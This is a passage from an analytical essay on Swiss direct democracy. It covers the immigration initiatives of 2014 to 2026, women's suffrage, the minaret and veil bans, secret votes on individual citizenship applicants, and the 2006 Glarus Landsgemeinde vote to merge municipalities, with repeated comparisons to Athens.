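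The first poll for the public broadcaster, SRG, found 37% in favour, and another in late January found 43%. On the day, 50.3% voted yes, and VareseNews' *From Ticino to Bern, how the Swiss have voted* (2014) put the margin at under 20,000 votes. Most initiatives lose support as the vote approaches, but this one gained thirteen points in about two months, although nearly everyone in authority advised against it. Some people may have planned to vote yes from the start but been unwilling to tell an interviewer. The Athenians who doubted the Sicilian expedition kept their hands down for a similar reason, but the Swiss could still vote as they wished because their ballot was secret.

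After the vote, 11% of yes voters told researchers they had wanted to register a protest. They made up more than 5% of all voters, and the result would have been reversed if one in ten of them had voted no. But a protest against the government's immigration policy is also an opinion about immigration, so these votes do not prove that the majority was accidental.

### The law of December 2016

The new constitutional article required caps and quotas that took account of the country's economic interests and gave priority to Swiss citizens. It also set a three-year deadline for renegotiating any treaty that conflicted with these requirements, but included no provision for what should happen if the other side refused.

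The EU did refuse. Within weeks of the vote, the Swiss government declined to sign an extension of free movement to Croatia, which had recently joined the EU. The EU then froze talks on Swiss participation in its research and student exchange programmes. In March 2016 the government proposed that Switzerland limit immigration on its own if it could not reach an agreement, but Parliament chose a much milder course.

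The law parliament passed in December 2016, two months before the deadline, contained no caps or quotas for EU citizens. It required employers in occupations with high unemployment to report vacancies to the public job centres before advertising them elsewhere, and to interview suitable candidates the centres proposed. The government at first defined high unemployment as 8% or more, and later as 5%. Employers could still hire someone from the EU. The EU accepted the law as compatible with free movement, Switzerland extended the agreement to Croatia, and Swiss researchers regained full access to the EU programme in January 2017.

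Opponents of the 2014 result had meanwhile launched an initiative to delete the new article from the constitution. They submitted more than 100,000 signatures in October 2015 but withdrew the initiative in December 2017, after the mild law had made it less urgent. Their campaign is poor evidence that voters regretted the decision, since the more than 1.4 million people who voted no in 2014 could have supplied all the signatures.

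### Whether parliament ignored the voters

The SVP called the law a breach of the constitution. The article required Switzerland to limit immigration by annual caps and quotas, but the law set none for the group that made up most of the immigrants. Voters could not have misunderstood the stakes, because the government had spent months telling them that caps would put the treaties at risk. A majority of voters and cantons had accepted that risk. Parliament, where the majority had always opposed the initiative, then wrote a law that protected the treaties and dropped the caps. If parliament can do that to an amendment that has met every requirement, a popular initiative has little more force than a petition.

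Defenders of the law replied that parliament had two sets of instructions from the people. Voters had approved the treaties with the EU in 2000 and had twice approved extending free movement to new member states, in 2005 and 2009. The article of 2014 required the government to renegotiate these treaties but not to end them. The initiative's sponsors had said in the official booklet sent to every voter that it did not require Switzerland to terminate its agreements with the EU, so the defenders thought they had little ground to object when parliament kept them. Once the EU had refused to negotiate, no law could satisfy both the article and the treaties.

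The SVP was right about the wording, since requiring employers to report vacancies is not a cap. The narrow margin is a weak excuse for departing from it, because an amendment that passes by 20,000 votes is as binding as one that passes by a million. The SVP's opponents were right that voters had never clearly chosen between caps and treaties, but that was a reason to ask them, and parliament instead made the choice itself. The government drafted alternatives to the repeal initiative that would have put the question to a vote, but abandoned them in April 2017.

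The sponsors had few ways to enforce the article. In Athens, a citizen could have asked a jury to cancel a decree that contradicted a law. Swiss courts must apply an act of parliament even if it contradicts the constitution, although the Federal Supreme Court can annul a popular vote, as it did with the vote on the marriage tax. The SVP could easily have collected the 50,000 signatures needed to force a referendum on the law, but chose not to, arguing that defeating the law would not produce caps. Nenad Stojanović, a political scientist, tried to force a referendum so that the people could have the last word, but collected far too few signatures.

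### Ending free movement, 2020

In 2018 the SVP and an allied group submitted an initiative that removed the ambiguity. It would have given the government twelve months to negotiate an end to free movement and, if that failed, required it to terminate the agreement. A clause in the treaties would then have ended the rest of the package automatically. According to Strasser (2020), in *Volk bestätigt bilateralen Weg und Personenfreizügigkeit klar*, the sponsors complained that parliament had applied the 2014 vote with great restraint and that nothing had improved.

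Voters rejected the initiative by 61.7% to 38.3%. Only Appenzell Innerrhoden, Glarus, Schwyz and Ticino accepted it. Ticino had been the canton most hostile to Schwarzenbach, but it had become one of the most reliable supporters of limits on immigration, partly because its residents worried about workers who commuted from Italy.

This is the best evidence that parliament had guessed correctly in 2016, since most voters kept the treaties when they had to choose. But circumstances had changed since the 2014 vote. The government said that net immigration had fallen to about 30,000 people a year by 2018. Parliament had also created a new benefit for older people who had used up their unemployment insurance, and Strasser has no doubt that it did so with the campaign in mind. The pandemic delayed the vote from May to September, and *Worse chances for the limitation initiative because of the Corona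 crisis* (Decadri, Malet and colleagues, 2020) found that the initiative lost support during the crisis. A vote in 2020 also could not give parliament permission for what it had done four years earlier.

### The ten-million cap, 2026

During the 2020 campaign the sponsors had warned of a "ten-million Switzerland", and the SVP made this the title of its next initiative. Switzerland had about 9.1 million people at the end of 2025, 1.7 million more than in 2002. According to the Swiss government, the initiative set two thresholds. If the population passed 9.5 million before 2050, the government and parliament would have had to act, mainly on asylum and on the right of immigrants to bring in their families. If it passed ten million, Switzerland would have had to leave treaties that contributed to the growth, including, after two years, the agreement on free movement.

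At the average pace since 2002, about 74,000 people a year, the population would reach 9.5 million in about 2031 and ten million in about 2038. Voters would therefore have had years to change their minds before the treaties were in danger, though repeal would have needed another double majority. Once the treaties were terminated, voters could not have reversed the decision on their own, because Switzerland can leave a treaty unilaterally but needs the EU's consent to return.

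The text also left parliament much less room than the 2014 initiative had. Under the official version in the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Volksinitiative «Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative)»* (2026), the government would have had to issue its own rules within a year, to apply until parliament passed a law. The drafters had probably learned from 2016. But a strict text loses votes. The SVP won with an initiative that let voters hope for both caps and treaties, and lost with two that spelled out the consequences.

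An SRG poll in late April and early May found 47% on each side and 6% undecided, according to Le News' *Swiss poll points to tight races on population cap* (2026). At the end of May, a poll by LeeWas (2026) found 52% against and 47% in favour. CNA's *Swiss reject population cap in referendum, avoiding EU clash and cheering business* (2026) reported a final result of 54.8% against, a clearer defeat than many analysts had expected.

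The campaign seems to have persuaded few supporters to switch sides. In the post-vote survey, 73% said they had known how they would vote from the beginning, 22% had decided during the campaign and 5% at the last moment. If all the undecided voters in the first SRG poll had voted no, the initiative would have won 47%. It actually won 45.2%, and the difference is within that poll's margin of error.

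A change in who intended to vote may also have helped the opponents. gfs.bern's *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 14 June 2026* (2026) found that people who trusted the government were now readier to vote than those who distrusted it, a reversal of the earlier pattern. On the day, turnout was 63% among both the least and the most trusting. Among voters, 68% of the least trusting voted yes, compared with 33% of the most trusting.

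Many opponents agreed that growth was straining the country, but thought the cap was the wrong answer. The most common main reasons for voting no were a belief that the initiative would not solve the problems (16%), moral or humanitarian objections (14%) and the shortage of skilled workers (12%). Le News' *Swiss say no to a 10m population cap* (2026) reports several splits between cities and their cantons. The city of St Gallen, for example, voted 68% no while its canton voted 53.7% yes. Monika Rühl, head of the business federation Economiesuisse, called the result a "yellow card" for politicians and companies.

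### Campaign methods and the charge of demagoguery

The SVP was as blunt in print as on its posters. In September 2020 its monthly paper, *Klartext* (2020), ran headlines accusing its opponents of brazen lies and the Greens of hypocrisy, and claimed that the EU treaties made the Swiss poorer. The other side used fear too. The government had spoken of economic suicide in 1970, and in 2020 the justice minister called the vote a question of Switzerland's fate. After the defeat of 2026, Thomas Matter, the SVP politician behind the initiative, said his opponents had run "pure scaremongering", according to Herbermann (2026). Each side had an interest in calling the other's warnings dishonest, and since Switzerland never left the treaties, nobody can check how much damage leaving would have done.

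Deception or incitement could have won the vote only in 2014, because the other three initiatives lost. The most misleading part of that campaign was the suggestion that Switzerland could cap immigration without losing its treaties with the EU. It resembled Egesta's promise of money in 415 BC, and the margin was so small that it may well have decided the vote. But it was a prediction about what the EU would do, and the government contradicted it in a booklet sent to every household, so those who believed the sponsors had at least read or heard the opposite.

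A campaign of several months does not reliably weaken an emotional appeal. Support rose during the 2014 campaign and fell only slightly during the 2026 one. The main advantage of a longer campaign was that it gave opponents time to answer. The crowd at the Arginusae trial frightened most objectors into giving way, whereas a Swiss opponent can publish a reply the next morning and repeat it until the vote without being shouted down. In June 2026, 85% of voters used the official booklet, more than any other source, and 80% read newspaper articles. fög's *Abstimmungsmonitor Juni 2026* (2026), a study of media coverage, found that the initiative received more attention than any other federal proposal since late 2018 and that the tone was very negative.

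Campaigns that spend more than 50,000 francs on a federal vote must now publish their budgets and name their large donors. By mid-May 2026 the two sides had declared 15.52 million francs for the vote on the population cap, nearly three francs for each citizen entitled to vote. This was the largest sum since disclosure became compulsory. The rule lets voters see who is funding the campaigns, but it does not limit spending. Nor does heavier spending guarantee a win. In the 2014 immigration vote, the opponents placed four fifths of the advertisements and lost.

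Online advertising makes false claims harder to answer, because opponents may never see them. *The Direct Democracy Paradox* (Capozzi, 2025) examined about 40,000 political advertisements on Facebook and Instagram from January 2021 to September 2025. Voters decided 42 federal proposals in roughly that period. Excluding advertisements shown mostly outside Switzerland left 34,559, with about 560 million views. Advertising rose sharply in the 30 days before a vote. The SVP's advertisements reached an older and more male audience than other parties' did, while the Greens' reached more women and younger people. In the 2023 election campaign, the SVP was the only large party to promote immigration as a subject.

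Proposals with a higher ratio of yes to no advertising passed more often. The correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Proposals were not clearly more likely to fail when advertisements for a no vote got more views. Capozzi acknowledges that the correlation does not show that the advertisements won votes, since a popular proposal attracts both money and supporters. The study's abstract nonetheless calls referendums "highly susceptible to invisible algorithmic persuasion", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The advertisements cost a total of about 4.5 million francs over nearly five years, less than a third of the budgets declared for the population cap alone.

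Even so, voters are relying more on social media. In June 2026, 42% used it for information, compared with 32% for the pension vote of March 2024. Meta, which owns both platforms, publishes political advertisements in a searchable library, so an opponent can look up a claim and reply to it. But the library gives only the age, sex and location of the people who saw an advertisement. It does not show which of their interests or habits Meta used to choose them, or whether the campaign or Meta's software made the choice.

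## Swiss votes on women's suffrage, minarets and citizenship

Foreign residents could not vote on any of the immigration initiatives, and Swiss women could not vote at federal level until 1971. A majority can debate for months, decide calmly and keep to its decision for decades, and still treat such people badly, because they cannot vote against it. Muslims with Swiss citizenship can vote, but they are too few to decide most results.

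### Women's suffrage, 1959 and 1971

Women in Zurich asked for the vote in 1868, when the canton was revising its constitution. According to the Swiss Parliament's history of women's suffrage, campaigners submitted a federal petition in 1929 with 249,237 signatures, nearly a third of them from men, but it led to no change. Rielle (2010) recounts in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»* that the government put the question off until 1951 and then issued a nine-page report concluding that it was too early to give women the vote.

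The government changed its mind because it needed women's cooperation to make civil defence service compulsory for them. Suffrage campaigners threatened to oppose the plan under the slogan "no duties without rights". In 1957, nine days before the vote on civil defence, the government proposed a constitutional amendment giving women the federal vote. The two chambers approved it by 96 to 43 and 26 to 12. Rielle thinks actual support was weaker than these majorities suggest. Many opponents voted yes or abstained so that the question would go to a popular vote, and some said openly that they hoped a defeat there would end the matter for a long time.

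On 1 February 1959 the men who voted rejected the women's suffrage amendment by 654,939 to 323,727, or about two to one. Only Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel accepted it. Opponents had argued that politics would damage family life, that voting on laws required special abilities, and that women did no military service. They also said women did not want the vote. A women's committee campaigned against the amendment, but nobody knew what most women thought. Parliament later turned down a proposal to ask them in a consultative vote.

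Women's suffrage became an issue again in 1968 because the government planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation about women's political rights. Women's organisations protested, and in 1969 the upper chamber blocked the signing until the government dealt with its reservations, according to Rielle's *Das Ende der Männerdemokratie* (2010). The government brought back the suffrage amendment, and this time nobody in parliament opposed it.

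On 7 February 1971, 65.7% of voters and 15.5 of the 22 cantonal votes favoured the amendment giving women the vote at federal level. The Swiss Federal Council (1971) reported 621,109 votes for and 323,882 against. Almost exactly as many men voted no as had voted yes in 1959. By then, ten cantons had introduced women's suffrage for their own affairs, and supporters could point to them as proof that women were able to take part and that no upheaval followed. Federalism had let some cantons try the change first, but it also let the more reluctant ones wait, since the amendment covered only federal votes.

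### The court order in Appenzell Innerrhoden

By 1990 only the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden still kept women out of cantonal votes. The canton's *Einführung des Frauenstimmrechtes (1990)* reports a 1969 survey of its women, in which 1,359 opposed women's suffrage and 1,093 favoured it. The men of the Landsgemeinde refused women full political rights in 1973, 1982 and April 1990. The last vote was three to two against, although the cantonal parliament had unanimously recommended approval.

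The 1969 survey is a weak defence of these refusals, because the 1,093 women who wanted to vote had no way to do so, and any woman who did not want to vote could have stayed at home.

After the third refusal, 53 women and 49 men from the canton complained to the Federal Supreme Court, which ruled in their favour on 27 November 1990. It held that the word "citizens" in the cantonal constitution included women. Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* lists earlier cases, from 1923 onwards, in which the same court had rejected such readings. In a case brought by 1,414 women in 1956, it said that the constitution's drafters had plainly meant men and that any change was a matter for the democratic process, which left the women dependent on the men whose decision they were contesting.

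The federal constitution had changed in 1981 to guarantee men and women equal rights. The canton had a reasonable counter-argument, because the 1971 amendment expressly left cantonal voting rights to the cantons, and before the 1981 vote the government had believed that this exception would survive. The judges decided that the exception protected the cantons only from the effects of the 1971 amendment and did not override the later guarantee of equality, which the canton had ignored for nine years.

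The court therefore overruled a local majority by applying a rule that a national majority had adopted. In 1959, opponents of women's suffrage had warned that it would endanger the Landsgemeinde tradition. In 1991, the women of Appenzell Innerrhoden attended their canton's Landsgemeinde for the first time and, together with the men, rejected an initiative to abolish it.

### Minarets and face coverings

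On 29 November 2009, 57.5% of voters accepted an initiative to ban the construction of minarets. Only Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Basel-Stadt voted no, according to Swissvotes. Switzerland had four minarets. The Swiss Federal Council's *'Yes' to popular initiative against the construction of minarets* (2009) confirmed that these would stay and that Muslims could still build mosques.

The result surprised nearly everyone. *Das Schweizer Minarettverbot* (Müller and Schlögel, 2010) reports that polls had predicted at most 35% in favour of the ban. According to the Migration Policy Institute, a leading pollster had found 53% against, which left at most 47% in favour, ten points below the result. Claude Longchamp, who ran the polling institute gfs.bern, suggested that people had lied about their intentions. Turnout was also higher than usual, and the ban's opponents had hardly campaigned, perhaps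 because they expected to win.

If Longchamp was right, some voters voted in a way they would not admit to an interviewer. A secret ballot protects voters whether they act out of prejudice or honest doubt.

Opponents of the minaret ban could not get a court to judge its content. The Federal Supreme Court refused to hear two challenges because Swiss law allowed no appeal against such a vote, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Ouardiri v. Switzerland*. Hafid Ouardiri, a former spokesman for the Geneva mosque, and several Muslim organisations then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In 2011 it declared their complaints inadmissible because the ban had not made any of them a victim, according to ECHR Blog's *Swiss Minaret Decisions* (2011). The Federal Supreme Court's later ruling on the marriage tax concerned false information given to voters, not the content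 of the proposal.

The judges added that Swiss courts could decide whether refusing permission for a particular minaret was compatible with the European Convention, according to Eurasia Review's *Strasbourg Turns Down Appeal Against Swiss Minaret Ban*. So a Muslim community would have to plan a minaret, apply for a permit and be refused before a court could rule, and few would spend money on a building that the constitution forbids.

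The committee behind the minaret ban also launched an initiative to ban face coverings in public, which passed on 7 March 2021 with 51.2% of the vote. The wording also covered masked rioters, but the campaign was mostly about the full Islamic veil. Researchers estimated that only a few dozen women in Switzerland wore one. Early polls had shown a comfortable lead, which shrank before the vote. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, with fines of up to 1,000 francs. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar French ban in 2014, an unfavourable precedent for any challenge there.

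The bans on minarets and veils had almost no effect on the people who voted for them, hardly any of whom had ever wanted a minaret or a veil. Voters deciding in 2020 whether to leave the EU treaties, by contrast, had to think about their own jobs.

### Same-sex marriage

Six months after the vote on face coverings, the same electorate supported a different minority by approving same-sex marriage. Parliament had passed a law allowing it, and opponents forced a referendum. On 26 September 2021, 64.1% of voters backed the law, with a majority in every canton. The first same-sex couples married in July 2022.

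This is good evidence that Swiss voters are not generally hostile to minorities, but weaker evidence that popular votes protect them, since parliament had already passed the law and the referendum could only delay or defeat it. Still, a law that has won a popular vote is harder for opponents to attack as an elite project.

A study of 300 national and cantonal votes since 1960, reported by Swissinfo, helps to explain the difference. Voters often approved proposals that helped language minorities and disabled people, but tended to reject those that helped foreigners and religious minorities. Minorities did worse when the public thought they were poorly integrated and held different moral values. The political scientist Adrian Vatter said that Muslims were disadvantaged both as a religious minority and because 90% of them were foreigners. Unlike most foreigners, gay and lesbian citizens can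 vote, and so can their parents, friends and colleagues.

### Voting on individual applicants

Results like these cannot show how voters would have treated a Muslim and a Christian who were otherwise alike, but votes in a few Swiss municipalities produced evidence of that kind. Foreigners who want Swiss citizenship need the approval of the municipality where they live, and until 2003 some municipalities decided each application by secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet describing the applicant's age, job, education, origin, language skills and degree of integration. Applicants who received a majority of yes votes became Swiss.

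In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) collected the leaflets and results of 2,429 such votes, held in 44 German-speaking municipalities between 1970 and 2003. On average, 37% of voters voted no, and 24% of applications failed. They compared applicants within the same municipality, holding the other details in the leaflets constant. The table shows how much some characteristics changed the share of no votes.

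| Characteristic | Compared with | Change in no votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia | Northern or western Europe | +14.6 |
| From Turkey | Northern or western Europe | +13.3 |
| From central or eastern Europe | Northern or western Europe | +6.2 |
| From southern Europe | Northern or western Europe | −1.4 (could be chance) |
| A period of unemployment | None mentioned | +5.6 |
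| Highly skilled job | Low-skilled job | −2.6 |
| Born in Switzerland | Born abroad | −2.1 |
| Ten more years in Switzerland | | −1.8 |
| Excellent command of the language | Sufficient command | −1.1 (could be chance) |

Origin mattered far more than anything else, although voters were legally supposed to consider language and integration. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 30 percentage points more likely to fail than similar applicants from northern or western Europe. Each extra decade of residence in Switzerland helped an applicant by 1.8 percentage points, so a Yugoslav would have needed about eighty more years there to make up for his origin.

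Voters might have known things about applicants that the leaflets left out. If gossip explained the penalty for applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia, the penalty should have been larger in small municipalities, but it was about the same in large and small ones. Hainmueller and Hangartner also calculated that a hidden factor could explain the result only if it predicted the outcome of a vote almost perfectly. The factor would also have to be associated with about nine times higher odds of coming from Turkey or Yugoslavia, and few personal qualities could meet both conditions.

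The study distinguishes two possible motives. Voters may have used origin as a rough guide to integration, which economists call statistical discrimination. If so, evidence of success should have helped applicants from distrusted groups most, and it did. A highly skilled job cut the no vote by about five points for Turks and Yugoslavs but made no difference for northern and western Europeans. The other possible motive is dislike of the distrusted groups. Consistent with this, the penalty was much larger in places that had voted against foreigners in a federal referendum in 1982. It was 20 to 30 points in the most hostile municipalities and 3 to 10 in the least hostile.

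Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute about 40% of the penalty to the first motive and 60% to the second. The split is approximate, because people who dislike a group are also likely to underestimate how well its members have integrated. Both motives led to discrimination that the Swiss constitution forbids.

The penalty for Turks and Yugoslavs rose in the 1990s as their numbers grew, while southern Europeans, who had arrived earlier, faced less and less opposition. Hainmueller told MIT News that contact with immigrants can remove prejudice. Another possible explanation is that voters stopped noticing southern Europeans as their share of the immigrant population shrank.

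These 44 municipalities had only about 4% of the Swiss population, but they were slightly less hostile to immigration than the rest of the country. The applicants had already passed federal and cantonal checks, and the votes leave out anyone who never applied because they expected to lose.

### When councils took over

In July 2003 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that secret votes on citizenship were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give reasons, which thousands of people voting in secret cannot do. The court also warned that voters might reject someone merely because of their ethnicity. Most municipalities decided by show of hands at a citizens' assembly, and some tried to keep this system by treating objections raised at the meeting as the required reasons. In 2004 the court accepted this only as a temporary solution. About 600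 of the municipalities that researchers later surveyed transferred the decision to their elected councils.

The change allowed a second study, Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), which used data from about 1,400 municipalities between 1991 and 2009. Leaving aside a few places where appointed commissions decided, it estimated this equation:

naturalisation rate = municipality effect + year effect + β × direct democracy + error

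The naturalisation rate is the percentage of eligible foreigners who became citizens in a year. The municipality effect captures fixed local characteristics, such as traditions, and the year effect captures changes that occurred in all municipalities at once. "Direct democracy" is 1 if citizens decided and 0 if the council did, so β measures the difference direct democracy made to the rate.

Under direct democracy, an average of 2 in every 100 eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The move to councils raised this rate by 1.22 percentage points to about 3.2, an increase of 61%, with a margin of error from 44% to 79%. In the three years after the change, the increase reached 115 to 130%. Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate that about 12,000 fewer people would have become citizens over five years if these municipalities had kept direct democracy.

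Better applicants probably do not explain the rise, because applications took three to five years to process and nobody could have timed theirs to benefit from the rulings. Naturalisation rates in the municipalities that switched had not been rising unusually fast before the change. The rate did not change for foreigners married to Swiss citizens, who follow a separate federal procedure in which the municipality has no say.

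Hainmueller and Hangartner think councils approved more people because councillors had to justify rejections, which a court could overturn. Voters could reject a qualified applicant without giving a reason. Of 37 municipal secretaries who discussed the causes in interviews, 25 said the duty to justify rejections played a major role. Turks and Yugoslavs gained most from the change. The effect was largest where the SVP was strongest and close to zero where it was weakest.

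A rival explanation is that councillors were more liberal than voters. Hainmueller and Hangartner reply that voters choose the councillors, and that the SVP held more council seats where it won more votes. A general difference in outlook should also have helped all immigrant groups about equally. These arguments are persuasive but not conclusive, because better-educated councillors might differ most from their voters in the most hostile places.

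The last test used appeals in the cantons of Bern and Zurich. Councils approved more people in the year after applicants won appeals, while unsuccessful appeals had no such effect. Citizens who still decided by direct vote showed no clear reaction, but that part of the test covered only 35 municipalities, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one on councils.

The case for the duty to give reasons is therefore good, but the reform changed several things at once. It gave the decision to a smaller group of elected people who had to explain their decisions and answer to a court. The study measures the combined effect of these changes much more reliably than the effect of any one of them.

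### Whether parliaments treat minorities better

Defenders of direct democracy point out that parliaments have discriminated too. In a 2005 review, John Matsusaka noted that legislatures passed almost all the laws segregating Black people in the American South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He found no convincing evidence that popular votes undermined minority rights more regularly than legislatures did. The Swiss government also delayed women's suffrage for decades before any federal vote took place.

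Most earlier research counted how often minorities lost in popular votes, with mixed results. Barbara Gamble (1997) found a bias against minorities, while Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette (1998) did not think the popular vote destroyed civil rights. Such counts cannot establish whether direct democracy is worse for minorities, because they do not show what a parliament would have decided. Few studies compared places with and without direct democracy, and those places also differed in their history and politics. The second citizenship study is stronger because the same municipalities made the same kind of decision under both systems.

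The Swiss evidence does not show that elected bodies are always fairer, because Swiss councillors worked under courts that could reverse their decisions. American courts, by contrast, upheld segregation for decades, and the Supreme Court accepted wartime measures against Japanese Americans. Matsusaka's examples are therefore compatible with the idea that legislators behave better when someone can make them justify their decisions, and count mainly against the belief that electing legislators is enough to make them fair.

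The results also may not apply to votes on general rules. Psychologists have found that people often judge an individual more kindly than the group he belongs to, so Hainmueller and Hangartner expect popular votes on whole groups to be harsher. The minaret ban fits that expectation, but the vote for same-sex marriage does not.

The decisions on women and minarets were unfair but stable. Men kept women out of federal votes for 123 years, and the minaret ban has stood for seventeen. Voters can correct a mistake when they feel its effects, as they may if the pension fund runs short. But women before 1971 and foreigners refused citizenship had no vote in the decisions that harmed them, so the voters' failure to reconsider did not show that the decisions were good. Some of the decisions changed only under pressure from women's organisations, a European treaty and the courts.

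Swiss voters have also shown some willingness to limit their own power. In a 2008 poll, 88% of voters agreed that citizenship decisions should not discriminate by origin. That June, 64% rejected an SVP initiative that would have let municipalities hold secret votes on applicants again and abolished the right of appeal. Many of these voters may have been no less prejudiced than those who had rejected Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, but they were voting on a general rule rather than judging a particular stranger from a leaflet.

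## The Glarus assembly and its municipal merger of 2006

Athens and Switzerland differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much the voting procedure mattered. The canton of Glarus offers a better test. It has the same federal courts, currency and neutrality as the rest of Switzerland, but its citizens pass cantonal laws much as the Athenians passed decrees. They meet in the open air, amend proposals on the spot and vote by raising their hands. If this procedure makes people rash, it should sometimes do so in Glarus too. The best candidate for a rash decision is the Landsgemeinde's vote on 7 May 2006 to merge 25 municipalities into three, although the government had proposed ten.

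### How the Landsgemeinde works

The Landsgemeinde meets once a year, on a Sunday in May, in a ring in the town of Glarus. Swiss citizens who live in the canton can vote there from the age of 16; until 2007 they had to be 18. People without a vote can watch from a separate stand, according to Glarnerland's visitor programme, *Glarner Landsgemeinde* (2025). Humanistische Union's *Die Agora von Glarus* (2006) finds a comparably broad form of direct democracy outside Switzerland only in the town meetings of New England.

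Before the assembly, the canton sends voters an agenda booklet with the proposals, the reasons for them and the cantonal parliament's recommendations. Parliament went through the contents of the 2006 booklet, *Memorial für die Landsgemeinde des Kantons Glarus 2006* (Kanton Glarus, 2006), at four sittings between December 2005 and February 2006. Citizens can submit their own motions, and the booklet lists even those that parliament considers too unimportant to discuss.

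The Landammann, the head of the cantonal government, chairs the meeting. Any voter may speak, but must first state a motion and then justify it briefly. Voters can move to amend, postpone, reject or send back a proposal, as long as the motion concerns a matter in the booklet. The Council of 500 restricted the Athenian assembly's business in a similar way, but unexpected outcomes were still quite possible in both places.

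The Landammann judges the majority by eye, as Hansen believed Athenian officials did. When a result is unclear, Swiss officials repeat the show of hands, and if they are still unsure, they may separate the two sides and count them. Hansen found a close parallel in Plato's *Laws*, where about 5,000 men in an imaginary city elect army officers by show of hands. They may dispute the result twice, but the third time the presiding officials decide. Plato often borrowed such details from Athens, so the passage is indirect evidence of Athenian practice.

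Athenian meetings usually took up only part of a day, as Hansen argued in *The Duration of a Meeting of the Athenian Ecclesia* (1979). Glarus shows that this is feasible. According to the official minutes, Kanton Glarus' *Protokoll der Landsgemeinde vom 7. Mai 2006* (2006), the voters held elections and dealt with twelve other items between 9.30, when the meeting opened, and 14.04, when it closed. An ordinary Athenian agenda had at least nine items. But Glarus has loudspeakers, and its voters can read the proposals in advance, so an Athenian meeting with the same business would probably have taken longer.

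From about 380 BC, nine councillors judged the votes in the Athenian assembly. They were drawn by lot and served for a single day, so, as Hansen points out, they could hardly have become good at it. Robert Marti, the Landammann who judged the merger votes in 2006, was also new to the task, because the meeting had elected him that morning.

### The motion for three municipalities

In 2006 Glarus had about 38,000 inhabitants and 70 local bodies: 25 municipalities, 20 school districts, 16 welfare districts and 9 citizens' corporations. About half the municipalities had fewer than 750 people. In its summary in *Fusion von Einheitsgemeinden* (Kanton Glarus, 2006), the government complained that it was becoming ever harder to find qualified people to run them.

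The plan to merge Glarus's municipalities took more than two years to prepare. A project team that grew to 50 members held eleven workshops and recommended nine municipalities in June 2005. The government preferred ten and consulted local authorities, parties and the public. Parliament supported the plan despite protests from the mayors.

At the Landsgemeinde, 14 people debated the merger for over an hour. Several opponents thought it unfair that the whole canton should decide which villages had to merge. The government's plan would have left four municipalities as they were, so their citizens would have been imposing on others a change that did not affect their own municipalities.

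Kurt Reifler, the fourth speaker, moved that the canton should have only three municipalities, in the north, centre and south. He argued mainly that this would resolve the complaint about fairness, because every municipality would have to merge. He added that, on the government's own figures, having three municipalities would save two million francs a year more than having ten. The government later put the savings at 4.5 million for ten and about 6 million for three, a difference of 1.5 million. A member of parliament warned that with only three municipalities, some villages might lose their nearby schools.

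Marti then put five questions to the vote.

| Question | Result | Shows of hands |
|---|---|---|
| Send the plan back for more work? | No | 1 |
| Merge Näfels and Mollis? | No | 1 |
| Merge Glarus, Netstal, Riedern and Ennenda? | Yes | 3 |
| Create three municipalities instead of the amended government plan? | Yes | 3 |
| Reject the merger altogether? | No | 3 |

The third vote had reduced the government's proposed ten municipalities to eight, so the fourth was a choice between eight and three. Some opponents of any merger may have voted for three because they expected the more drastic plan to fail in the final vote. Mathias Vögeli, the mayor of Rüti, later said that those who wanted no change had chosen the wrong tactics.

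Such tactics could easily have backfired. Suppose 48% of voters wanted no merger, 30% wanted three municipalities, and 22% wanted eight but preferred three to no change. In an honest vote between eight and three, eight would win by 70% to 30%, because the opponents of a merger would choose the smaller change. If half the opponents voted for three instead, three would win by 54% to 46%. It would then win the final vote by 52% to 48%, and the opponents would get the result they liked least. Nicias' bluff in 415 BC had failed in a similar way. No one can know how many people in Glarus voted tactically.

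The result surprised the government, but the idea was not new. The Social Democrats had promoted it, as Hirter reports in *Fusion zu drei Gemeinden im Kanton Glarus* (2006), and the government had considered a three-municipality version and thought it workable, but the canton had prepared in detail only for ten. The voters had adopted a principle and a deadline, and officials still had to work out the rest.

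Other amendments from the floor have had large effects. Before the merger, one forced the canton to reduce its government departments from seven to five. In September 2021 the Landsgemeinde amended a new energy law to ban new oil and gas heating systems, which went further than parliament had proposed. In a federal vote, citizens could only have accepted or rejected the text parliament had written.

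### Voting and speaking in front of neighbours

For the last three votes on the merger, Marti asked the other four members of the government to help him judge the third show of hands. In the choice between eight municipalities and three, they declared the government's own plan beaten, so bias is unlikely in that vote. They had more reason to favour the merger in the final vote, since the alternative was to keep all 25 municipalities. Nobody counted the hands, and Schwartzberg has asked why assemblies kept estimating votes after formal counting existed. They likely did so partly to save time, since the merger alone took eleven shows of hands.

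Open voting also exposes people to pressure. In 415 BC some Athenians were afraid to raise their hands against the Sicilian expedition, and in Glarus a villager who wanted to abolish the local municipality might have had to vote for it in front of the mayor. Glarus voters rejected the advice of their government, parliament and many mayors, so deference to the authorities did not decide the result. Pressure from friends and neighbours is harder to rule out, because the minutes record only speeches and results.

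Research on citizenship applications gives a less favourable picture of open voting. Most municipalities that voted on applications did so by show of hands, and approvals rose once councils took over the decisions. So many people had apparently been willing to reject qualified applicants in front of their neighbours.

Turnout is hard to compare with turnout in cantons that vote by ballot, because nobody counts the people in the ring. It is probably lower, since everyone has to come to the same place on the same morning, while postal voters have several weeks. In 2006 Peter Straub asked for a ballot on the merger so that people who were ill or otherwise unable to attend could take part, but Marti ruled the motion out of order.

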